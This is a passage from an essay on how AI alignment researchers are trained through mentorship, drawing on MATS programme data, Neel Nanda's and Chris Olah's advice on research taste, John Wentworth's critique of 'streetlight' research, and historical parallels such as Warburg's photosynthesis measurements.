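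Other scientists could reject Warburg's conclusion without waiting for him to change his mind, because they could measure the same quantity themselves. They could also measure it without manometry, so a fault in the technique that Warburg and Emerson shared could not have misled everyone. Even so, the experiments that persuaded most of the field came more than thirty years after Warburg's first figure.

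The larger studies also come from fields with ways of checking a master's work. A mathematics student can go through a supervisor's proof line by line, and an outsider in biomedicine can run an experiment that others can repeat. Without such checks, an apprentice who doubts his master has to judge the disagreement by standards he learned from that master. If those standards are wrong, as Warburg's rule about carbonate solutions was, he may have no way to find out.

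## What carries over to AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. Some of this work is experiments on existing models, such as mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Some is mathematical theory about how any very capable agent would behave.

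Many researchers call the field preparadigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. They mean that its members do not yet agree on the main problems or on what would count as solving them. A commenter on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an attack on the field's priorities, pointed out that leading theorists all list different hard problems. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, published his list, Paul Christiano replied with 27 points of disagreement.

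The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study also disagreed about individual projects, agreeing barely more often than chance when they scored proposals alone. Reviewers in the social sciences hardly do better, but their journals have built up a fairly consistent record over decades, and alignment is too young to have one. A newcomer to alignment therefore needs a mentor's judgement more than a newcomer to biochemistry does, and has fewer ways to check it.

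### How newcomers train

The best-documented way into alignment research is MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers, called fellows, with established researchers. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About 80 per cent of recent applicants got one. During the main programme, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get unstuck.

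At the minimum of one hour a week, a fellow spends ten hours with a mentor over the programme, or about 60 if the meetings continue through a full year's extension. Krebs spent four years in Warburg's laboratory, and Warburg had met Fischer almost daily for three years. Some alignment mentors offer more time. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is not unusual. Fellows there also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

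MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023-24 (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). By 2026, each cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of the programme's admissions. The number of fellows per mentor fell from about three to just over one. Ma and colleagues found that apprentices did better when their master had fewer students, so this change should help if a result about doctoral students applies to a ten-week fellowship.

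MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, an online exchange about its admissions. It also accepted all the mentors who applied in 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a study of the programme's own data, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, about 600 went forward to the mentors and about 120 received offers.

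At MATS, mentors choose from applicants who pass a central screening. For the cohort starting in January 2027, applicants to the empirical track took one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill. Those who passed then applied to particular mentors, who could interview them and set trial tasks. Mentors and applicants ranked each other, and the final matching used both sets of rankings. Fellows in this cohort receive $19,200, another $24,000 for computing, and free housing. Three quarters of those who took part before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security.

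AI companies also train newcomers, through their own fellowships and through MATS. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentor a group of MATS fellows together. The mentors pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and makes the important decisions. The project usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Fellows often get funding and mentorship to continue after the programme, and many go on to long-term jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research.

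A doctorate offers far more time, usually four to six years. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends the groups of David Bau at Northeastern University and of Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. But Nanda has no doctorate and thinks the years are often better spent elsewhere. He thinks the important thing is to work with and learn from a better researcher, and that supervisors differ more from one another than universities do from companies. He warns students against choosing the most famous supervisor, who is likely to have the least time for them. Xing and colleagues suspected something similar about large research groups.

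### From Olah to Nanda's fellows

Nanda belongs to one of the clearer lineages in the field. After graduating from Cambridge, he did several research internships, including one with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023). He then worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability. By the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He also mentors MATS fellows.

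MATS's *Summer 2022* lists a paper by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda. They tested universality, the idea that different neural networks learn the same internal mechanisms, which Olah and his colleagues had proposed in 2020. The evidence was mixed. They could describe the whole family of mechanisms that small networks learned for one type of task, but which of these a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. This is a small example of researchers testing an idea from earlier in their lineage instead of simply inheriting it.

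The lineage now has another generation of mentors. Nanda tells newcomers to write to people who recently joined his team or wrote a good paper with him at MATS, because those people have more time to help than he does.

A similar chain links organisations. MATS alumni helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists Apollo among the organisations whose staff mentor new fellows. It does not say whether the founders are among those mentors.

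### What mentors say they pass on

In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah separates taste from technique, much as Zuckerman's laureates did. He describes taste as the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. Technique includes skills like handling vials and pipettes in chemistry, or training models and programming well in machine learning. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

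Olah designed his *Research Taste Exercises* to speed this up. In the first one, a newcomer lists research ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each one. Olah admits that a rating is generally worse feedback than carrying out the idea, but a learner can get far more ratings than results. Someone who finishes a project every four months gets three results a year, but would get 240 ratings from a mentor who rates 20 ideas a month. Olah thinks such exercises helped him and occasionally people he mentored, but he calls himself "hardly an expert" and tells readers to take the exercises with a grain of salt.

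Nanda's series of posts from 2025 gives the fullest account of how research taste develops. He uses the term more broadly than the laureates did. It covers the choice of problem and every other decision in a project where the right answer isn't obvious, such as which odd result to follow up and which experiment would convince a sceptic. His definition therefore includes some of what the laureates would have called standards of work.

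Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which starts with poor settings and improves by adjusting them in response to many examples. But research supplies few examples. Researchers may discover a badly designed experiment within hours or days, but a badly chosen project can take months to recognise, so they get the least practice at the judgements that matter most. Nanda thinks a mentor helps by supplying answers early. In machine learning, a network usually learns faster from examples labelled with the right answer than from trial and error with an occasional reward, and he sees a mentor's advice as playing the same role as those labels.

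Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, a student should predict the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. When the prediction is wrong, the student should find out what the mentor noticed, then restate the reasoning in different words until the mentor agrees with the summary. Snyder did something similar when he asked himself what Axelrod would do, but he had already left the laboratory and could not check his guess.

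For Nanda, taste includes intuition, a thorough knowledge of the field's concepts, a sense of which questions matter for its larger aims, and enough conviction to persist through setbacks. He is wary of conviction, though, because people generally become confident long before their intuitions are any good. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas, and he finds it helps them a lot to see some of those ideas fail. By contrast, at least one of Zuckerman's laureates remembered gaining self-confidence in his master's laboratory.

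In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) starts from the assumption that many research findings are false and that researchers must work actively to avoid believing them. This is difficult because too little scepticism "just feels like doing research". He also tells newcomers to be especially suspicious of exciting results. Suppose that 40 of 100 results are true and 60 are false, and that one in ten of the true results and three in ten of the false ones are exciting. Only four of the 22 exciting results are then true, or 18 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of all results.

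### Lineages without a prize

Nobody can repeat Zuckerman's count of laureates who trained under other laureates for alignment, because the field has no accepted prize that identifies its best researchers. MATS, a mentorship program, reports that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. These figures show that other researchers notice the work, but not that it has made any AI system safer. There is therefore no direct evidence that the most successful alignment researchers concentrate in a few lineages.

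A count of prominent researchers with prominent mentors would also need a base rate, the share of all researchers in the field who had such mentors. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, and about a tenth of its alumni had helped found organisations. In a small field, many future leaders will have passed through MATS even if it taught them nothing. Similarly, if laureates trained half of all the scientists in a field, half of its prizewinners would have laureate masters even if the training made no difference.

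The founders of AI alignment research are a problem for the argument because they had no masters in the field to learn from. Either they developed good judgement anyway, in which case personal contact with a master in the same field is not strictly necessary, or they did not, and newcomers may be learning poor judgement from them. New sciences often begin with people who trained in another one, as the physicist Max Delbrück did before he helped found molecular biology. But Delbrück could soon learn from experiments whether he had chosen good problems, whereas alignment's founders were mostly writing about systems that did not yet exist.

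The direct evidence that mentors mainly try to pass on standards and taste comes only from mentors themselves. Nanda expects newcomers to spend at most a month learning the basic techniques of interpretability from tutorials, papers and AI models, and then to start doing research. He says a good mentor suggests early projects, helps decide which experiments to run, looks for flaws in results and points out missing skills. One of the most valuable things he does for MATS fellows is pressing them to abandon a project that isn't working. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested needed similar help because they kept patching papers they should have started again.

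Mentors might value their own judgement more than their fellows do. Alignment researchers have not asked apprentices what they learned in nearly as much detail as Zuckerman did in her interviews. *MATS fellow selection* reports that when MATS mentors rate fellows on four qualities, the four scores rise and fall together. A single overall impression seems to account for most of the variation, so these ratings would not show whether a fellow had gained taste or just become a better programmer.

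The short programmes also limit which kind of taste a fellow can practise. Several mentors set the project or offer a short list, and the fellow decides how to carry it out. This gives a beginner a sensible problem, and Nanda recommends it because learning to have good ideas takes so long. But a fellow who spends ten weeks on a mentor's idea gets far more practice in choosing experiments than in choosing problems. The extension gives fellows more independence, so it probably matters more for learning to choose problems.

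### How much contact a newcomer needs

*Two rules for good research taste* agrees with Polanyi that taste is tacit and that nobody can pass it on effectively without direct experience. But the essay describes taste as the product of repeated contact with reality, which a researcher can get while working alone. This directly supports doing experiments and only indirectly supports finding a master.

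Nanda likewise advises newcomers to look for a mentor, although he considers mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it needs only modest computing power and experiments give results quickly. Students can practise on published papers by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then comparing their predictions with the paper. He warns, however, that papers leave out failures and often contain mistakes. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make.

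Even the exercises that depend on a mentor do not require working as closely with one as Krebs did with Warburg. A mentor could rate a list of ideas by email. The student needs someone with good judgement who will respond to particular decisions and explain the reasons, and an hour a week may be enough. The physicists whom Collins studied got some of what they needed by telephone.

An AI model might eventually do this job, but the best one in Baig and colleagues' test matched safety researchers' preferences much less often than another researcher did. For now, the evidence from alignment research supports a weaker version of the third premise. Contact with a mentor speeds up learning, especially of judgements that would otherwise take months to test, but people can acquire at least some taste without it.

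### Training, selection and connections

Selection in alignment is two-sided, as it was among laureates, and MATS makes this explicit by having mentors and applicants rank each other. This produces better data than anyone has for Nobel laureates. *MATS fellow selection* compares what the programme knew about applicants with how mentors later rated those it accepted. In three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Most of the differences in ratings therefore reflected qualities that were not visible at the start, changes during the programme, or inconsistency in the mentors' ratings.

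A coding test shows how a programme can select for something without gaining from it. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Among fellows, however, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. Coding ability may still be useful, because applicants who got in despite low scores must usually have been strong in other ways, which can hide the benefit of coding among fellows. The recommendation was nonetheless to give the test less weight or drop it.

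Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it selected them. Either the changes did not bring in better fellows, or mentors began rating them against a higher standard.

Fellows also gain connections, which could help their careers even if they learned nothing. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a 2025 survey in which alumni said how the programme had helped them:

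| Benefit | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Skill was the most common single answer, but the three benefits closest to sponsorship (résumé, connections and references) together received 75 mentions. The 123 alumni who replied were self-selected and probably more successful than the rest. Like Zuckerman's laureates, they were also judging causes from memory. But they had more reason to play down the help they received than what they had learned, so the survey is reasonable evidence that sponsorship matters.

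An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, quotes one person who felt "much more 'in the alignment world'", knew more people and had heard of more opportunities. Nanda says employers learn little from a reference unless they know and trust the person who wrote it, which is one reason he thinks programmes like MATS are so useful. Connections also help people get into MATS. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicts selection better than any other kind. Someone who already knows people in the field therefore has a better chance of meeting more of them, which is how cumulative advantage begins.

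None of this measures how much the training itself achieves. The best evidence for that comes from Waldinger's study of German mathematicians and from the Japanese physics students whose advisers left, but it applies to alignment only by analogy. Those students worked under their teachers for years, and mathematicians and physicists largely agreed on what good work was.

MATS could test this more directly by comparing the later work of applicants who got offers with that of applicants on its waiting list. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 applicants on the waiting list, who were presumably almost as promising. The comparison would remove much of the effect of selection, but not all of it, because the mentors still preferred the applicants who got offers. If 75 per cent of the fellows stayed in the field, a single cohort would have a good chance of revealing a difference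 only if about 54 per cent or fewer of the waiting-list group did. MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect a smaller effect. Reviewers would also have to judge the quality of the research without knowing who had been a fellow. Even then, any advantage could come from the connections fellows made as much as from the teaching.

### Wentworth's streetlight

The premise that inherited standards are sound is the hardest to defend in alignment, and Wentworth's essay is largely an attack on it. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks they work on problems where progress is easy and neglect the ones that will determine whether humanity survives.

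He explains this mainly by selection, using two imaginary newcomers who enter a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer, for example because someone has tampered with the sensors. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He produces some modest results, so he carries on and keeps getting funded. Funders can easily see his progress but cannot easily measure whether it matters, and over time the field fills with people like him.

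Wentworth also thinks that individuals flinch from deep problems. A newcomer notices one, sees no way to start on it, turns to something easier within seconds, and only later finds a justification. Companies have a similar bias, because an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer whichever theory of safety allows it.

If he is right, apprenticeship makes the problem worse. The researchers who stay long enough to become mentors are those whose problems gave early results. They will recommend similar problems in good faith, and a fellow who learns to predict their answers, as Nanda advises, will learn the same bias. Over 240 ratings, a mentor's random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the fellow learns a consistent preference for tractable problems more accurately.

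Wentworth assumes that most of the alignment field is working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. His account therefore explains how a whole field could go wrong, but it doesn't show that alignment research has.

His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He says he has tried to train newcomers and found no substitute for years of technical study. Nanda's experience suggests a problem with this, since he finds that research taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring unhelpful habits. Neither offers a systematic comparison. One commenter sensibly asked whether physicists who had looked at the hard problems were making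 progress or only looking at them for longer.

### Replies and the case for experiments

Some replies corrected Wentworth's facts. He had blamed recruitment through university clubs devoted to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and said that most newcomers were ordinary science undergraduates. A commenter with figures from MATS answered that undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of recent fellows, that about half of those accepted were working professionals, and that student groups ranked low among the places where applicants had heard of the programme. These figures weaken Wentworth's account of who enters the field, but not his account of who stays.

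Others argued that researchers can also make the opposite mistake, refusing to be distracted by easier work and spending years on a hopeless approach. The risk arises because theorists disagree about which problems are hard and important, so most of them must be wrong. The commenter who made this argument guessed that such stubbornness had harmed alignment as much as the search for easy results, and pointed to the many research programmes of 2018 that had since made little progress. Alice's decision to give up might then have shown good taste, though Wentworth would say that somebody still has to solve her problem.

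Leo Gao, another researcher, compared alignment with the development of language models. For years, many experts dismissed neural networks as shallow imitations of intelligence, and the papers that later proved most important, including one showing how performance improves with scale, got little attention at first. So work that seems to avoid the central problem can turn out to solve it. Gao also observed that most work in any field is poor. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, not about average quality. But he agreed that interpretability was different from the work he was attacking, and said it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

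This concession matters because the best-documented lineage in alignment, from Olah through Nanda to his fellows, works on interpretability. Wentworth's criticism applies less to this lineage than to the rest of the field, and the part that does apply is mainly a worry about time.

The strongest disagreement came from a commenter who thought the field had spent too long on theory. The commenter argued that early alignment theory relied on loose analogies with evolution and on unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, and that researchers only started to learn about real systems when they experimented on them. Defenders of theory answered that simplified assumptions are normal in mathematics. They also asked what researchers can predict about superintelligent systems from the experiments, and argued that anyone who tries to answer will soon fall back on the same analogies.

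Experiments on current models do expose some mistakes quickly. Nanda gives the example of a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by pushing the model's internal activity in a meaningful direction they had found. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, as long as the push was strong enough to disrupt the model. A student of the inventors could have run this check without anyone's permission, as Emerson did with Warburg's measurements, but with much less effort.

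Nanda now thinks that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, are useful but less promising than he once hoped, and he has become much more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Anyone who learned to imitate his taste a few years ago would have absorbed a view he has since given up. It counts in the field's favour that evidence changed a leading mentor's mind, but the change also shows how quickly inherited taste can go out of date.

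Theoretical alignment research offers a less encouraging example. A commenter once supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, said that it had suffered from being an echo chamber and from engaging too little with earlier research. When the institute more or less declared defeat on its mathematical approach, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed, which the commenter considered a mistake. If the commenter is right, outsiders adopted the founders' pessimism without an experiment or a proof to support it.

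### Judgements that wait for future systems

The quick feedback from experiments mostly concerns models that already exist. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rates most current language models as pretty well aligned, but its author remains very worried about later ones. An experiment can show that a method works on today's models, while a mentor may have chosen the method for its value against systems that do not yet exist. Some researchers think that studying models deliberately trained to misbehave can supply much of the missing evidence about future systems. Others expect more capable systems to behave in new ways that such studies would miss. *How I Think About My Research Process* makes appropriately limited claims about where it applies. Nanda wrote it for interpretability and hopes it will also be useful in other experimental sciences with quick feedback, and only "possibly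 even beyond that".

Short programmes can spread an untested judgement quickly. Suppose a mentor's view of which problems will matter takes five years to test, and fellows begin mentoring others two years after they start. By the time anyone knows whether the view was right, the fellows' own fellows will have begun teaching it. Warburg's figure for photosynthesis misled people for more than five years, but nobody was harmed in the meantime. Many alignment researchers fear that the decisive evidence about their theories could come from a dangerous system that someone has already built.

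Funding adds to the pressure for early results. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one junior researcher thought that almost everyone at that stage spends too long producing papers. The researcher said that one good paper helps to establish credibility, but that short grants require visible progress, and that they would have changed course sooner without such grants. Another commenter, defending MATS, agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to fund some of them to explore for one or two years. These comments directly support part of Wentworth's account, but they come from only a few people.

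In the same discussion, a doctoral student in physics asked how to begin, worried that MATS would lead straight to streetlight research. One person advised the student to avoid much influence from the existing field and to think about minds and AI from scratch, using tools from physics. Another recommended MATS as a way to learn one subfield well and several others slightly, hear people argue about priorities, and drop the mentor's project afterwards if it seemed useless. The first person replied that a newcomer would find the project hard to drop, because by then it would have used up their motivation and the people around it would have shaped their sense of what was worth doing. The student could reduce that risk by also finding a second mentor who disagreed with the first, but would still have to choose between their views before the AI systems they disagreed about existed.
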